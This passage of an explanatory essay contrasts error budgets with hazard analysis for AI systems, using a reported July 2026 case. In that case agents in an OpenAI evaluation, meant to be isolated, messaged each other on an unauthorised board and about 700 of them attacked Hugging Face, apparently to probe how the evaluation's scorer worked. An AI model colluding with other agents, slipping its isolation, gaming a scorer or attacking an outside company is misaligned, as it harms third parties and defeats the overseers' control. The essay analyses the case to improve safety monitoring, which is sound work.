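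Hazard analysis identifies dangers but doesn't estimate their probabilities, and operators can't use it to find out whether factual errors have doubled since Tuesday. It is also harder to apply to language models, because nobody can list everything they might do. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by assuming that the model may produce any output and asking what would prevent the worst outputs from causing harm.

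### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The consequences extended beyond the evaluation to a real intrusion at another company. Besides the two-week pause in training, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and a US senator opened an investigation.

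The attack was a negligible share of requests. Suppose a developer's models give a billion responses a day and the objective is 99.99%, which permits 2.8 million failures in four weeks. If each of the 700 agents counted as one failure, the attack would use 0.025% of the budget. Under a specification like the invented assistant's, it would use none, because that specification excludes staff tests and the agents were not answering the public.

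The attack also violated two assumptions behind the arithmetic, that agents fail independently and that they don't interfere with the measurement. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, about one would have joined, but agents that exchange messages don't fail independently. METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

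An error budget covers only the kinds of failure it was designed to detect. A budget for factual errors could have accurately measured those errors in ChatGPT's answers that month, but a healthy budget would not have been evidence that the company's systems were safe.

A hazard analysis would start from the loss, such as an attack on an outside company, and work back to the conditions that made it possible. One hazard in this case was that supposedly isolated agents could communicate. An operator could set a limit of zero messages between such agents and stop the evaluation at the first one. The analysis would also examine how quickly the operator's staff would learn of an attack. This attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.
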